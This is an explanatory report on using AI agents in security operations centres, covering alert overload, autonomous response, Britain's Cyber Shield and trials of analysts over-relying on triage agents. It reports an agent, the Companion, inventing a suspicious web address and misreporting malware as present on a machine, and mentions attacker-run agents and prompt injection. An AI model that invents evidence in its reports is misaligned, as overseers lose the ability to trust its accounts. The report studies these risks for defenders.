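Hugging Face says it now pages a responder within minutes of a serious signal, on any day of the week. The mention of days suggests that the weekend was part of the problem, although the company does not say so. The company also tightened the rules on what software may start on its clusters, and noze reports that it blocked programs there from obtaining a server's credentials. These last two changes limit what an intruder can do before anyone responds, even if the triage model is wrong or a person is slow.

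The company has not published a test of the new paging. Hatagale, whose employer sells security testing, suggests replaying the recorded attack against a defender's tools and noting which action first sets off an alarm. The replay should also include a normal day's traffic, to count the false alarms the same settings would produce. That count matters because nobody outside Hugging Face knows how often its triage model raises false alarms or how many intrusions it has missed. Catching this intrusion does not establish either figure. The intruders made thousands of failed attempts and were not trying to stay for months, so a patient spy would be a harder test.

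Whether faster paging would have stopped this intrusion depends on when the first clear signal appeared, and that time has not been published. If it appeared on Saturday afternoon, a responder could have cut the intruders off before they took control of the clusters, at 22:43 UTC that evening according to noze. If the signals became clear only when combined on Monday morning, the new paging would have helped very little.

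## Why do defenders delegate to agents, and why is it harder for them than for attackers?

Defenders say they hand work to agents mainly because they receive more alerts than people can read and because attackers move faster than people can respond. Agents can help with the alerts by sorting and investigating them, without touching a live system. The speed of attackers is a reason to let agents act on the network by themselves, which raises difficulties for defenders that attackers mostly do not face.

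### More alerts than working hours

If a SOC receives 2,000 alerts a day and an analyst needs ten minutes for each, examining them all would take about 333 hours. Ten analysts on eight-hour shifts could examine only 480 alerts, even without breaks, leaving 1,520 unexamined. Clearing the queue would take about 42 analysts every day.

These numbers are illustrative, and measured ones depend heavily on what a team counts as an alert. The research computing centre in Illinois had at least 24,000 alerts a day and nine people. If all nine had spent an eight-hour shift only on alerts, they would have had about 11 seconds for each one. National figures are even less useful for judging one team's workload. The NCSC's Early Warning service, which tells organisations about suspected compromises, matched more than 50 million events in a year, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*, but those events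 concerned organisations all over the country.

An agent can help the team clear its queue, but leaves it with little idea of which attacks were missed. If the agent closes 80% of the 2,000 alerts and passes on the other 400, the ten analysts need 67 hours to review those and have 13 hours left. In that time they can recheck 80 of the 1,600 closed alerts, or 5%. If the agent has wrongly closed ten real attacks, a random check of that size has only about a 40% chance of finding any of them.

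Defenders create some of the alert volume themselves. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), an essay by the researcher who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, describes organisations that buy a stack of security products, switch on every alert and send everything to the SOC. Better-chosen alert rules would shorten the queue without AI. But somebody has to know which alerts the organisation can do without, and any rule the team switches off might have caught a real attack.

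### How much time does a defender have?

CrowdStrike measures "breakout time", the time from when an intruder first gains access to when they reach another machine or gain greater privileges. In criminal attacks it averaged 29 minutes in 2025, and the shortest was 27 seconds. CrowdStrike sells monitoring software, so short times help its business, but nobody has offered better figures.

The NCSC makes a different claim about speed. In July 2026, it said that activities that once took attackers weeks can now take minutes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered "Cyber Shield" for Defense*. Its examples are reconnaissance and finding software flaws, much of which happens before a break-in. Defenders respond to faster discovery by patching sooner, and to a shorter breakout time by containing intruders sooner. They may have days to patch but only minutes to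 contain an intruder.

MalwareTech accepts CrowdStrike's figures but doubts that AI explains them, since breakout times were already falling before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. He also wrote in September that AI-automated attacks were "still extremely rare". That claim no longer looks right, given the ARTEX campaigns and the FBI's alert about them in November. His evidence on what models could do was already out of date when he wrote, because he relied on AISI's April test of Claude Mythos Preview, and a newer version had finished the same range twice as often in May.

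His argument about where defenders lose time doesn't depend on how common AI attacks are. After an alert, somebody triages it, the SOC declares an incident, other departments discuss what to do, and somebody carries out the remedy. In many organisations the SOC doesn't control that last step, and the whole process can take days. The average intruder moves on within 29 minutes, so a remedy that takes 30 minutes comes too late even if an agent triages the alert instantly. The whole organisation has to respond within that time, and an agent that only triages can shorten only one of these steps.

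### Why defenders cannot copy attackers

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, opens *One does not simply defend agentically* (NCSC, September 2026) with security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that the difficulties of attack are always technical and those of defence always political. An attacker needs a working exploit and a way to avoid detection, but a defender has to solve technical problems and also persuade the people who own and use the systems.

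Attacking agents also often get clearer feedback than defending ones. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports Chismon's point that an exploit either works or fails, and malware either contacts its operator or doesn't. An attacking agent can try something, see the result and try again. Defensive work often has no such signal. If an agent blocks an address and nothing bad follows, the block may have stopped an attack, or there may have been no attack.

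Defenders also suffer more from their own errors than attackers do, because they work on the systems they are trying to protect. Chismon gives the examples of a patch that takes down the VPN staff use to connect from outside and a firewall rule that breaks part of the business. He concludes that a person has to weigh each action and answer for it. He adds that some board members would see little difference between an attack that takes down the company's IT and a botched defence that does the same.

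MalwareTech, who is critical of security vendors' claims about AI, takes a similar view of the agent's task. The attacking agent needs only one route to its goal, but the defending agent has to work out where the intruder is, what they have obtained, which remedy to use and whether it worked, while keeping services running and staying within the law.

Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, which sells AI security services, replied that attackers cannot let their agents run freely either. He said an attacker's agent can scan the wrong target or leave evidence that leads to an arrest, while an engineer whose agent breaks the VPN faces discipline or a lawsuit at worst (Global Security Mag's *"AI set to help cyber attackers more than defenders", UK official warns*). He is right about attackers who must stay hidden, but the threat of arrest matters much less to a group working for its own government, such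 as GTG-1002, and less to anyone whose country won't extradite them.

Krell and Chismon largely agree on what to do about it. Krell wants organisations to approve certain low-risk, reversible actions in advance. Chismon offers five criteria for judging the risk of an automated action: its reach, its impact, how critical the affected system is, how predictable the result is, and whether the team can reverse it. Summarising threat reports for an analyst is low-risk on all five because it changes nothing. Isolating one employee's laptop is fairly low-risk. Adding a firewall rule across a hospital is high-risk on the first three, and although the team can remove the rule, that would not undo any harm done during the hours when a ward had no access to patient records.

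The criteria work only if the team can tell whether an action is safe. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* reports that Chismon wants research on how to prove this. He asks, for example, whether AI could analyse traffic logs and show conclusively that an organisation knows every route its clients use to connect. This would be hard to prove from logs alone, because three months of records could miss a connection that the finance department uses once a year. If an agent closed that apparently unused route in February, the problem might not appear until December.

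### Agents that learned on simulated networks

An attacker can start with a model, some tools and a target, but Dotterrer and colleagues argue that defensive automation needs extensive integration, validation and coordination across the organisation. For a security operations centre, integration means connecting the agent to the log store, the software on each machine and the system that controls accounts. Validation means testing the agent on the organisation's own network, including old, unusual systems that staff are reluctant to change. Coordination means agreeing with the owners of those systems on what the agent may do.

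They also describe a circular problem, in which organisations that don't trust agents delay using them and so can't gain the experience they need to write sensible rules for them. The argument comes from three months of discussions within the team that made it, at a US military institute, not from a comparison of real deployments. It closely matches Chismon's account, although he writes from a civilian agency.

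An agent can practise in simulation without damaging a real network. According to Dotterrer and colleagues, most autonomous defence agents rely on reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from a score. Researchers simulate a network on a platform such as CybORG. At each step, the agent receives a description of the network, picks an action such as isolating a machine, and gains or loses points. Over many rounds, it learns which actions tend to score well in which situations.

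Agents of this kind are good at quick tactical choices, such as which machine to isolate, but have trouble on real networks, partly because the simulations often assume that the agent has complete information about the network. A real defender sees only part of the activity on it, with errors and delays. An agent that learned to isolate a machine as soon as its status changed to "compromised" could not apply that rule on a network where no such status exists and the only evidence is an odd login from 20 minutes ago.

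The agent's design also ties it to the network it was trained on. These agents usually take an input of fixed size. If a simulation has 50 machines and describes each with four numbers, the agent's input is exactly 200 numbers. Adding a 51st machine makes it 204, so engineers must adapt and retrain the agent. Retraining takes a lot of data and computing, and real organisations add and remove machines all the time. The list of possible actions is also fixed, so if the security team buys a tool that can do something new, engineers have to change the agent before it can use the tool.

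The simulation also provides the clear score that Chismon finds missing in real defence. Its designers decide how many points an agent loses for isolating a healthy server, and the agent learns to accept disruption whenever it expects to gain more points than it loses. A hospital and an online shop would choose very different penalties. An analyst also cannot easily find out afterwards why the agent acted, because what it learned is spread across the weights of a neural network.

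Agents built on language models avoid some of this. They read text, so people can describe a new machine or tool to them, or tell them that the old Java must stay. But they are slower and vulnerable to prompt injection, and a test on a quiet laboratory network is still a poor guide to how they will behave on a live one.

### Britain's Cyber Shield

Despite these problems, the British government plans to use AI agents to help protect energy, water, healthcare, transport and financial services. Its security minister announced this "national cyber shield" in April 2026. The next month, the director of GCHQ, the intelligence agency that includes the NCSC, confirmed plans to have it running within five years (Computer Weekly's *National cyber shield could be ready in five years*).

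The NCSC bases its design on human security teams, in which a "red" team attacks its own organisation as an exercise and a "blue" team defends it. Red agents would look for weaknesses, and blue agents would respond to threats in real time. They would share what they learned across organisations, so an attack on one water company could prepare the others. ITPro's *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'* reports that the agents would first find vulnerabilities and threats, then automate remedies, and only later detect and contain breaches, which leaves the riskiest work until last.

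The plan is less clear about who would be in charge. Individual organisations would have control and authority over the agents, but Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* (2026) also describes limits set by owners, government bodies or regulators, and operations that agents would run on behalf of the UK. These arrangements can conflict. If the NCSC wanted to block a malicious web domain nationally and a hospital supplier also used that domain, somebody would have to decide, perhaps within minutes, whether the hospital could refuse.

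Practitioners mostly welcomed the aim but doubted it would be achieved. All those quoted here work for security companies, and their concerns tend to relate to what their companies sell. Michael Adjei of Illumio, which sells software that divides networks into zones, expects old infrastructure and slow patching to keep defenders from working at machine speed. Kevin Marriott of Immersive, a training company, asks what will happen to all the weaknesses the agents find. Michael Jepson, who runs penetration testing at CybaVerse, mostly sees weak passwords and misconfigured systems, many of which he thinks an agent wouldn't flag.

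Marriott's question is the hardest to answer, regardless of what his company sells. The Record reports that the NCSC itself has warned of a "patch wave", in which AI reveals flaws faster than most organisations can fix them. If a red agent finds 500 weaknesses at an organisation that can fix 50 a month, the staff have ten months of work and a difficult choice about which weaknesses to leave open.

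In November 2026 Cyber Shield, a five-year programme, was still in its early stages. The NCSC is to supply the core platform and the data, while industry builds the defensive tools. techUK, a trade body for technology companies, was still working out how its members could take part. Chismon wrote in September that agentic defence was not ready to be relied on, so his agency does not expect organisations to wait for Cyber Shield.

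### Should a SOC run without people?

Some in the industry want to go further and take people out of the SOC's response entirely, because they see people as the bottleneck. *Autonomous AI Defense* (Aubley, 2026) calls for taking AI "off the leash" so that defenders can find and remedy threats at machine speed. In TechRadar's *Agentic attacks demand agentic defenses*, a field technology chief at GitLab argues that defenders must use agents to counter attackers' agents. GitLab sells a software development platform that includes AI agents. His examples are about finding and fixing flaws in code before anyone exploits them, which is much safer than letting an agent disconnect live machines.

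Rik Ferguson of Forescout, which sells tools for tracking devices on a network, thinks security teams working at human speed will struggle. He also warns in Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments* that a wrong defensive action in a hospital or industrial plant can be as disruptive as the attack. He sees the best opportunities in triage, connecting related evidence and early intervention.

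In *The autonomous SOC*, Ibrahim (2026) calls the idea a dangerous illusion. Blocking an unusual application might stop a breach at one company and halt a vital process at another, so no response is correct everywhere. When an automated decision goes wrong, the company cannot shift the blame to an algorithm. Ibrahim is a vice president of sales engineering at Exabeam, which sells software to SOC analysts and would lose customers if SOCs stopped employing them.

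His alternative is closer to autonomy than his title implies. He wants people on the loop, setting policies and limits but not approving every action. His agents would therefore also disconnect machines before anyone had looked, provided people could understand the action, reverse it and trace it afterwards. The two sides disagree mainly about how many actions meet those conditions and who is responsible for them.

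MalwareTech calls the AI-run SOC a "band-aid", yet for certain alerts he wants software to isolate the machine immediately, with no person involved. He objects to having a language model choose the response when a fixed rule could trigger it. A SOC therefore has to decide separately whether a person must approve an action beforehand and whether an agent or a script should choose it.

### Which steps need speed?

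The clearest case for letting a defender's agent act without a person is the theft of passwords from a computer's memory. When someone logs in to a Windows machine remotely, the machine may keep a scrambled form of the password, called a hash, until the session ends. An intruder who copies the hash can often use it to log in elsewhere without learning the password. If IT staff have used a powerful account to fix the machine, the intruder may be able to take over the whole network.

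Ordinary work almost never sets off the alerts for this kind of theft, so MalwareTech recommends an automatic rule that immediately disconnects the machine and locks the account. Most endpoint detection and response (EDR) products, which monitor individual machines, can already do this. He estimates that a leading language model would take between 20 seconds and four and a half minutes just to process a text as long as his essay. An agent that reads the evidence before acting may therefore also be too slow to stop an intruder who breaks out in 27 seconds.

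How sure the software should be before it acts depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose a successful attack would cost £500,000 and isolating the machine in time would prevent it. If wrongly isolating a laptop costs £50 in lost work, isolation is worthwhile on average whenever the chance of a real attack is above about 1 in 10,000. If wrongly isolating a central server costs £100,000, the chance has to be above about 17%. An alert from the detector in the earlier example, whose alerts were real 15% of the time, would justify isolating the laptop but not quite the server.

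These figures are invented, and the calculation leaves out what happens when a rule fires often. Staff who lose their laptops to false alarms every week will demand that someone switch the rule off, so it matters that MalwareTech limits his advice to alert types with few false positives. The calculation also treats the choice as final, but a person might spend five minutes finding out more before deciding what to do about the server. That delay is worthwhile if the intruder still has some way to go, but very damaging if the intruder is about to do what the agents did at Hugging Face, where they took two clusters within a second of getting the right credential.

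A rough sorting of a SOC's work by the time available looks like this:

| Step | Time available | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Isolating a laptop after clear signs of password theft | Seconds | Whether the rule is already switched on |
| Locking an ordinary employee's stolen account | Seconds to minutes | Whether the SOC has the authority |
| Cutting off a server that many people use | Minutes | Knowing who depends on it |
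| Replacing a stolen password that other software uses | Minutes to hours | Finding everything that would break |
| Patching a newly discovered flaw | Hours to days | Testing the patch |
| Rebuilding the intruder's path and returning machines to service | Days to weeks | Missing evidence and thorough checks |

In the first row, and often in the second, machine-speed attacks therefore do require a response without a human, but a script is usually enough. Agents can help more in the middle rows, where a person needs to know quickly which services use a server or a password, and an agent can search for the answer while the person decides. In the last two rows, waiting 15 minutes for approval makes almost no difference.

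A team can also give itself more time by securing its systems before an attack starts. Windows can keep password hashes in a protected area that intruders on the machine can't normally read, and it can give each computer a different administrator password, so that one stolen password doesn't open the rest. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* reports that 88% of the incidents at large organisations in the NCSC's latest annual review began through four familiar routes, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts. Teams can close these routes in advance, but doing so costs money and interrupts people's work, so executives often refuse.

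## Do analysts rely too much on the agents that advise them?

When an agent only gives advice, the analyst who reviews it is the safeguard, but only if the analyst would notice a wrong answer. The most direct evidence comes from a randomised trial in which Microsoft planted errors in its own phishing agent's advice. A longer study in a university SOC shows how analysts treat an agent's work on real alerts, but not how often that work was right.

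### Microsoft's trial with planted errors

Microsoft's agent sorts emails that employees have reported as possible phishing. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) used 93 randomly chosen emails that Microsoft's staff had reported. Expert graders found 11 malicious and 82 harmless. He recruited 167 security analysts from outside the company and gave each a queue of 25 emails to classify as malicious or not. They could read each email's text, list its links and look at screenshots of what the links opened.

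Bono assigned the analysts at random to three groups. The 52 in the control group received their emails in random order and heard nothing about AI. Another 56 received the emails that the agent had classified as malicious before the others, saw its verdict beside each email, and could open a short explanation of the verdict. The remaining 59, the "blind" group, received their emails in the same order as the second group but did not know that an agent had sorted them.

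The agent had made no mistakes on the 93 emails, so Bono had to create some by reversing its verdict on certain emails and attaching explanations that fitted the false verdicts. If a malicious email imitated a notice from Microsoft 365, for example, he used the explanation that the agent had written for a genuine notice. Each queue contained one malicious email that the agent had supposedly cleared and one harmless email that it had supposedly labelled malicious. The agent's verdicts on the other 23 emails in each queue were correct.

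Bono told the analysts who saw the verdicts that about 80% of "malicious" verdicts and 95% of "not malicious" verdicts were correct. The verdicts in their queues matched these rates exactly, with 4 of 5 and 19 of 20 correct.

| Agent's verdict | Analyst's mistake | Analysts who saw the verdict | Control group | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correct | Clearing a malicious email | 12% | 18% | 0.37 |
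| "Malicious", wrong | Flagging a harmless email | 54% | 48% | 0.57 |
| "Not malicious", correct | Flagging a harmless email | 14% | 35% | 0.009 |
| "Not malicious", wrong | Clearing a malicious email | 46% | 17% | 0.001 |

(The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the verdicts had no effect.)

When the agent wrongly cleared a malicious email, about 26 of the 56 analysts who saw its verdict missed the attack, compared with about 9 of the 52 controls. The same readiness to accept a "not malicious" verdict also helped these analysts, who wrongly flagged far fewer harmless emails than the controls.

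Bono claims in the paper's abstract that analysts "were not prone to rubber-stamping the agent's malicious verdicts". The word "malicious" is essential, but he omits it in his discussion, where he writes that analysts do not simply rubber-stamp the agent's verdicts. He then acknowledges that they were less diligent about emails the agent had cleared. Readers who see only the broader statement would miss this result, which is the most worrying in the trial.

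Even the narrower claim is less certain than it sounds. Each analyst saw only one wrong "malicious" verdict, and the groups were so small that, by a rough calculation, the effect of that verdict could be anywhere from 13 percentage points fewer mistakes to 25 points more. Bono also found that analysts who saw the verdicts spent 53% more time on malicious emails than the controls. They evidently looked at these emails, but the extra time does not show that they were looking for reasons to disagree.

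The order of the emails may also have contributed to the misses. Analysts who saw the verdicts worked through five emails labelled malicious and then 20 labelled harmless, with the planted miss somewhere among the 20. After many newsletters in a row, a person may expect another one whatever the agent advises. The blind group saw the emails in the same order without the verdicts, so its miss rate would separate the effect of the order from that of the verdicts, but Bono's table of errors compares only the other two groups.

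Microsoft sells the agent that Bono tested. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, a 2026 survey, raises the same concern about an earlier Microsoft trial of its Security Copilot assistant with 149 novice analysts, calling it an unblinded vendor evaluation that nobody independent has repeated. Bono's 46% figure is more credible than most vendor findings because it does not make the product look good.

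The task was also short and artificial. The analysts had never used the agent and had no inside knowledge of Microsoft, and no real network was at risk. Bono ranked them by speed as well as accuracy and paid the top tenth $85, compared with $35 for most of those who made an honest effort. Analysts who have worked with an agent for months might check it less than these people did if its verdicts have been good, or more if it has had one bad miss.

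The planted errors may also have been unusually easy to catch, because the agent had originally classified those emails correctly. Emails that an agent misclassifies on its own are probably harder for people too. On such emails, analysts working without the agent might miss more than 17%, and the gap between the groups could be smaller.

### Was it reasonable to follow the agent?

The analysts had a good reason to accept a "not malicious" verdict, since they had been told, truthfully, that 95% of such verdicts were correct. Of every 100 emails the agent cleared, about 95 would be harmless and 5 malicious. Analysts with the control group's error rates would flag about 4 of the malicious emails and 33 of the harmless ones, so only about 11% of the emails they flagged would be malicious. An analyst who felt suspicious but deferred to the agent would therefore usually have been right.

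The payment scheme also favoured deferring to the agent. Analysts earned four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one. On the 20 emails that the agent cleared in each queue, analysts with the control group's error rates would earn an average of 15.7 points, and those with the error rates of the group that saw the verdicts would earn 18.5. An analyst who accepted all 20 verdicts without opening any emails would earn 19 and finish faster.

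By the trial's own scoring, the analysts did not trust the agent too much. They followed a source they knew to be good and still caught more than half of the planted misses.

That defence depends on how heavily a missed attack is weighted against a false alarm. Bono gave it four times the weight. Above a ratio of about five to one, reading the emails with the agent's verdict in view does better than accepting every verdict. Above about 14 to one, the control group's more suspicious habits do best. A false alarm about an email may take a few minutes of someone's time, while a stolen password can let an intruder into the network, so many organisations would put the ratio well above 14. They would also need enough staff to deal with the extra false alarms.

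### Closing cleared emails unseen

Unlike the version in the trial, Microsoft's product closes the emails it judges harmless, and analysts review only the rest. Bono calls this "resolve-benign" and argues that the trial supports it, because analysts mostly agree with the agent's "not malicious" verdicts.

Bono calculates that analysts with the agent find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as those without it, and he attributes 83% of the gain to skipping the emails that the agent cleared. No group in the trial worked this way. Bono calculated the figure by combining the analysts' results on emails that the agent called malicious with the agent's own verdicts on the others. He also assumed that the agent makes no mistakes. With the planted error rates, and with 20% of emails malicious, the figure falls to 3.1.

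Suppose that employees report 1,000 emails, of which 120 are malicious, and that the agent catches 80% of those. Microsoft's internal measurements put the real agent close to that level. It clears the other 24. If it also calls 24 harmless emails malicious, it clears 880 emails altogether. The trial's error rates then give these results for the 880:

| Who reviews the cleared emails | Malicious emails missed | Harmless emails wrongly flagged |
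|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 24 | 0 |
| Analysts who see the agent's verdict | about 11 | about 120 |
| Analysts with the control group's error rates | about 4 | about 300 |

Bono says there is "little benefit" in showing analysts the cleared emails, which is hard to reconcile with the second row, where analysts catch 13 attacks that the agent missed. But at one minute per email, finding those 13 would take almost 15 hours, or more than an hour for each. A small SOC could reasonably decide to spend that time on something else.

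Going by the third row, a team could use its analysts in a way that takes less of their time. If it hides the agent's verdict and gives analysts a random tenth of the cleared emails, those 88 emails will contain two or three malicious ones on average, and the analysts should find about two. This would stop few attacks, but over several months the team could estimate how many malicious emails the agent misses. Without a check like this, a team that closes emails unseen learns about a miss only when the attack succeeds.

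Bono also concludes that the productivity gains come with "no protection costs". With the planted error rates, the agent and the analysts together caught 70% of malicious emails under resolve-benign, because the analysts dismissed some attacks the agent had correctly flagged. The control group caught 79%. After Bono adjusted for the analysts' experience, the gap shrank to 4 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

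The 4-point drop in the share of attacks caught could be due to chance, but it could also be real. Bono set out to test whether that share would stay within a narrow margin of manual work, such as 3 points, so his estimate falls just outside that margin. In the worked example, a 4-point drop would mean about five more missed attacks. When he assumes an agent that makes no errors, the combined result is better than manual work. Whether resolve-benign is safe therefore depends heavily on how many attacks the agent misses in the buyer's own email, which a trial on Microsoft's email cannot establish.

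### Fourteen months in a university SOC

Analysts treat an agent differently when the alerts are real and they have to sign the report. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, describe 14 months in the SOC of a large American university, where most analysts were students working part time. Two doctoral researchers joined the team, worked shifts and built an agent called the Companion around the team's routine. Six experienced analysts chose to use it during the last four months, and the researchers examined 108 of their tickets. (A ticket is the record of one alert and what the team did about it.)

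The Companion read a ticket, searched the logs, looked up suspicious addresses, found out whose device was involved and drafted a report. Its tools were read-only, so it could not directly change the university's systems by disabling an account, isolating a machine or closing a ticket. A failed investigation wasted time, and an analyst who believed a wrong report could still close a ticket on a real attack.

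Analysts reused all or part of the Companion's text in 98 of the 108 final reports (91%), but they kept its verdict on 67% of the tickets and its recommendation on 69%. In many other cases, they filed the evidence almost unchanged and deleted the proposed action. The 91% figure therefore mostly measures how useful the Companion's clerical work was.

The published counts also show in which direction the analysts corrected it:

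| Companion's draft verdict | Closed as benign | Closed as uncertain | Closed as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (38 tickets) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40 tickets) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30 tickets) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

Analysts changed 36 verdicts, making only two of them more serious. Local knowledge justified many of the other changes. Fifteen of the "uncertain" tickets that analysts closed as benign involved the same kind of network tunnel, which students at the university often set up on their own devices. The Companion had no tool for finding out that this was normal.

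The analysts accepted all 38 "benign" drafts, and in Bono's trial this kind of verdict led people to miss attacks. All 38 may have been correct, but Banstola and colleagues did not have anyone independently reinvestigate the tickets. They say that analysts who had read the Companion's reasoning could not independently judge its accuracy, and they suggest hiring other analysts to redo some of the tickets.

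The researchers still think their observations ease the worry that analysts trust the agent too much, because analysts were suspicious at first, changed verdicts and caught some errors. In one case, the Companion named a suspicious web address that appeared neither in the alert nor in any search result. The analyst discovered this by asking where the address had come from. That shows one analyst was paying attention on one ticket. Nobody knows how many invented details went unnoticed, and analysts sent the Companion a follow-up message on only 17 of the 108 tickets.

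Reuse shows that analysts relied on the Companion, but the study did not measure its accuracy, so it is unclear whether that reliance was warranted. Any accuracy figure would also be hard to generalise, because analysts chose which tickets to give the Companion and three of them supplied 100 of the 108. To reduce the chance of mistakes being overlooked, the managers had admitted only analysts with at least six months' experience. A SOC that gave the same agent to new staff would have less protection against those mistakes.

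The time savings are also approximate. Banstola and colleagues estimate that the three heaviest users saved 30–50% of their time per ticket. One closed tickets in a median of 7.6 minutes and estimated that the work took about 15 minutes by hand. Another took 20.6 minutes and had estimated 8 minutes for a routine ticket and 20 to 30 for a complex one, so any saving depends on which tickets the analyst chose. The recorded times include interruptions, which makes the Companion look slower than it was. However, the manual times come from memory, and no one timed the same kinds of ticket with and without the Companion.

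One analyst used the saved time to examine tickets in more depth, which would improve security. The same analyst later said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion", a habit that could become a problem if the agent were unavailable.

### What analysts ask for, and what worries them

Analysts with a plain chatbot seem to use it mostly for small jobs. In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) studied 3,090 questions that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire asked GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. About 31% were about computer commands, typically what a command found during an investigation would do. Another 22% were requests for help with writing. Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts used the model to make sense of evidence and made the important decisions themselves.

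The set-up made this result likely. GPT-4 had no access to eSentire's security systems, and company rules prohibited analysts from giving it confidential information. It could hardly investigate an alert under those conditions, so the analysts' restraint is weak evidence of how they would treat an agent that delivers a finished verdict.

An analyst can also be misled without asking the model for a verdict. If the analyst asks what a command does and the model wrongly describes it as a routine update, the analyst may close the alert. Singh and colleagues did not assess whether GPT-4's answers were right, so their study does not show how often this happened. CSIRO's *AI cybersecurity study* announces a follow-up that will use two years of data and include analysts' accounts of their experience.

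Incident summaries have a similar weakness. Banstola and colleagues describe a study by Kramer and colleagues in which 18 analysts worked with summaries of 50 real incidents. Summaries that a language model wrote alone often omitted critical details or contained factual errors, while those that analysts and a model wrote together took less effort and were easier to read. A manager or the next shift may have seen only the summary, which makes omissions particularly hard for them to notice.

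People who work in SOCs recognise the danger. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. In almost all the interviews, practitioners rated over-reliance highest of the five language-model risks presented to them. A few admitted that they did not always verify a model's output.

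The practitioners gave several reasons why checking declines. Junior staff know too little to dispute an answer, tired or busy staff accept it as a shortcut, and some people feel less responsible for a decision they share with a machine. One SOC manager described a gradual change in which an analyst skips a review because the model has been working well, then skips another, until the model is making more of the decisions, though nobody decided it should. These are opinions from people who already used language models, not measurements, but a session with 25 emails would be too short to detect the process they describe.

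Many of the practitioners wanted language models to err towards false positives and leave the final check to people. Bono's trial gives some reason to doubt that this would work. About half the analysts flagged the harmless email that the agent had wrongly called malicious, and so did nearly as many of the controls, who had no agent. People had trouble judging those emails, and passing on more of them would lengthen the queue without making them easier to judge.

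Another practitioner argued that over-reliance would not matter if the models stopped making errors. But an agent that makes very few errors could be harder to supervise than a mediocre one, because people may overlook its rare mistakes just as they overlook rare threats.

### Explanations, confidence scores and evidence

Many of the practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed wanted a model to give its reasoning and sources. Others doubted that this would help, because a model can argue convincingly for a wrong answer. Research outside security supports both views. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper about language models that audit software, reviews studies of people and reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone.

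Bono's analysts may have treated the two verdicts so differently because a malicious verdict takes less effort to check than a harmless one. In one of his examples, the agent calls an email malicious because the email imitates a message from the document service DocuSign and links to an unrelated website. An analyst can check that link in seconds. In another, the agent calls an email harmless because it found no evidence of phishing and the sender, branding and unsubscribe options fit a newsletter. The analyst has to repeat the whole investigation to check that the agent overlooked nothing.

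Bono did not test this idea. His analysts received the verdict, the accuracy figures and the explanation together, and some may never have opened the separate file containing the explanation. A trial that gave some analysts only the verdict and others the verdict with its explanation would show whether the explanation made the misses more or less common.

In the university study, analysts used the Companion more once its evidence was easy to check. At first, it gave accurate written descriptions of its search results, but analysts hardly used it, and one insisted on repeating every search. The researchers then made the software attach screenshots of each page it consulted to its report. The Companion had handled only three tickets in the four weeks before this change, but analysts used it on 48% of all tickets in the last four weeks of the study.

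The screenshots may not account for all of the improvement, because other things changed during those months, including the layout of the reports. The Companion's language model could write false text but could not produce an image, so a screenshot from a reputation service proved that the service had returned the result shown.

A genuine screenshot can still support a wrong conclusion. One alert included a link to background information about a piece of malware. The Companion looked up the malware, found that it was dangerous and reported it as though it were on the university's machine. A screenshot of the page would have been authentic, but an analyst checking the report also needed to ask whether the malware had any connection with the machine. The analyst who closed the ticket as benign evidently saw that it had none.

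Screenshots also show only the searches that the agent ran. If it never checked the log that contained the intruder's login, no screenshot would show that. Easily checked evidence can therefore make analysts too confident in a "benign" verdict, which usually rests on the agent having found nothing.

Singh and colleagues recommend that tools present evidence before recommendations, so that analysts form their own view. The Companion's users appear to have worked in a somewhat similar way, keeping the evidence and often deleting the advice. Presenting evidence first makes analysts less likely to simply accept the agent's answer, but they still depend on the agent to choose what to show them.

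The accuracy figures in Bono's trial did not show analysts which verdicts to doubt, because the same 95% applied to every cleared email, from an obvious newsletter to a well-made imitation. A confidence score could direct attention to the doubtful cases if it were lower for the imitation than for the newsletter, and if it made that distinction correctly often enough for analysts to rely on it.

The cost of each mistake decides when to act on a score, just as it does when isolating a machine. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, put this as a formula:

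escalation threshold = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed attack)

If a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for investigating an alert is a 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%, chance that it is malicious. An analyst should therefore investigate an alert rated "15% likely to be malicious", even though they may be inclined to close it. Bono's payment scheme implies a threshold of 20%. An analyst as good as the controls would be right about 11% of the time when suspecting an email the agent had cleared. Because 11% is between the two thresholds, that analyst should defer to the agent in the trial but not in a SOC where a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm.

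Chowdhury and Tanvir also report that badly presented confidence scores lead to more missed attacks, but they tested this in a simulation, without analysts. They assumed that a person shown a raw score would escalate an alert only at 70% or above, compared with 50% for a person shown no score. The higher threshold was bound to let more attacks through. The simulation shows how many more would be missed in one set of network data if analysts behaved this way. Chowdhury and Tanvir have designed a study to find out whether analysts do, but have not yet run it.

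There is more direct evidence for asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer. *Trusting the Tool* reports that this reduces over-reliance, though Singh and colleagues note that delaying the answer can also lead people to ignore good advice. Deciding first also removes much of the time saved in a SOC, since the analyst has to investigate every alert before seeing the agent's answer. Bono's control group illustrates the likely trade-off. It missed far fewer of the emails that the agent had wrongly cleared, but raised false alarms on 35% of the harmless ones that the agent had correctly cleared. The method therefore suits a sample of alerts, or the few where a miss would be very harmful, better than the whole queue.

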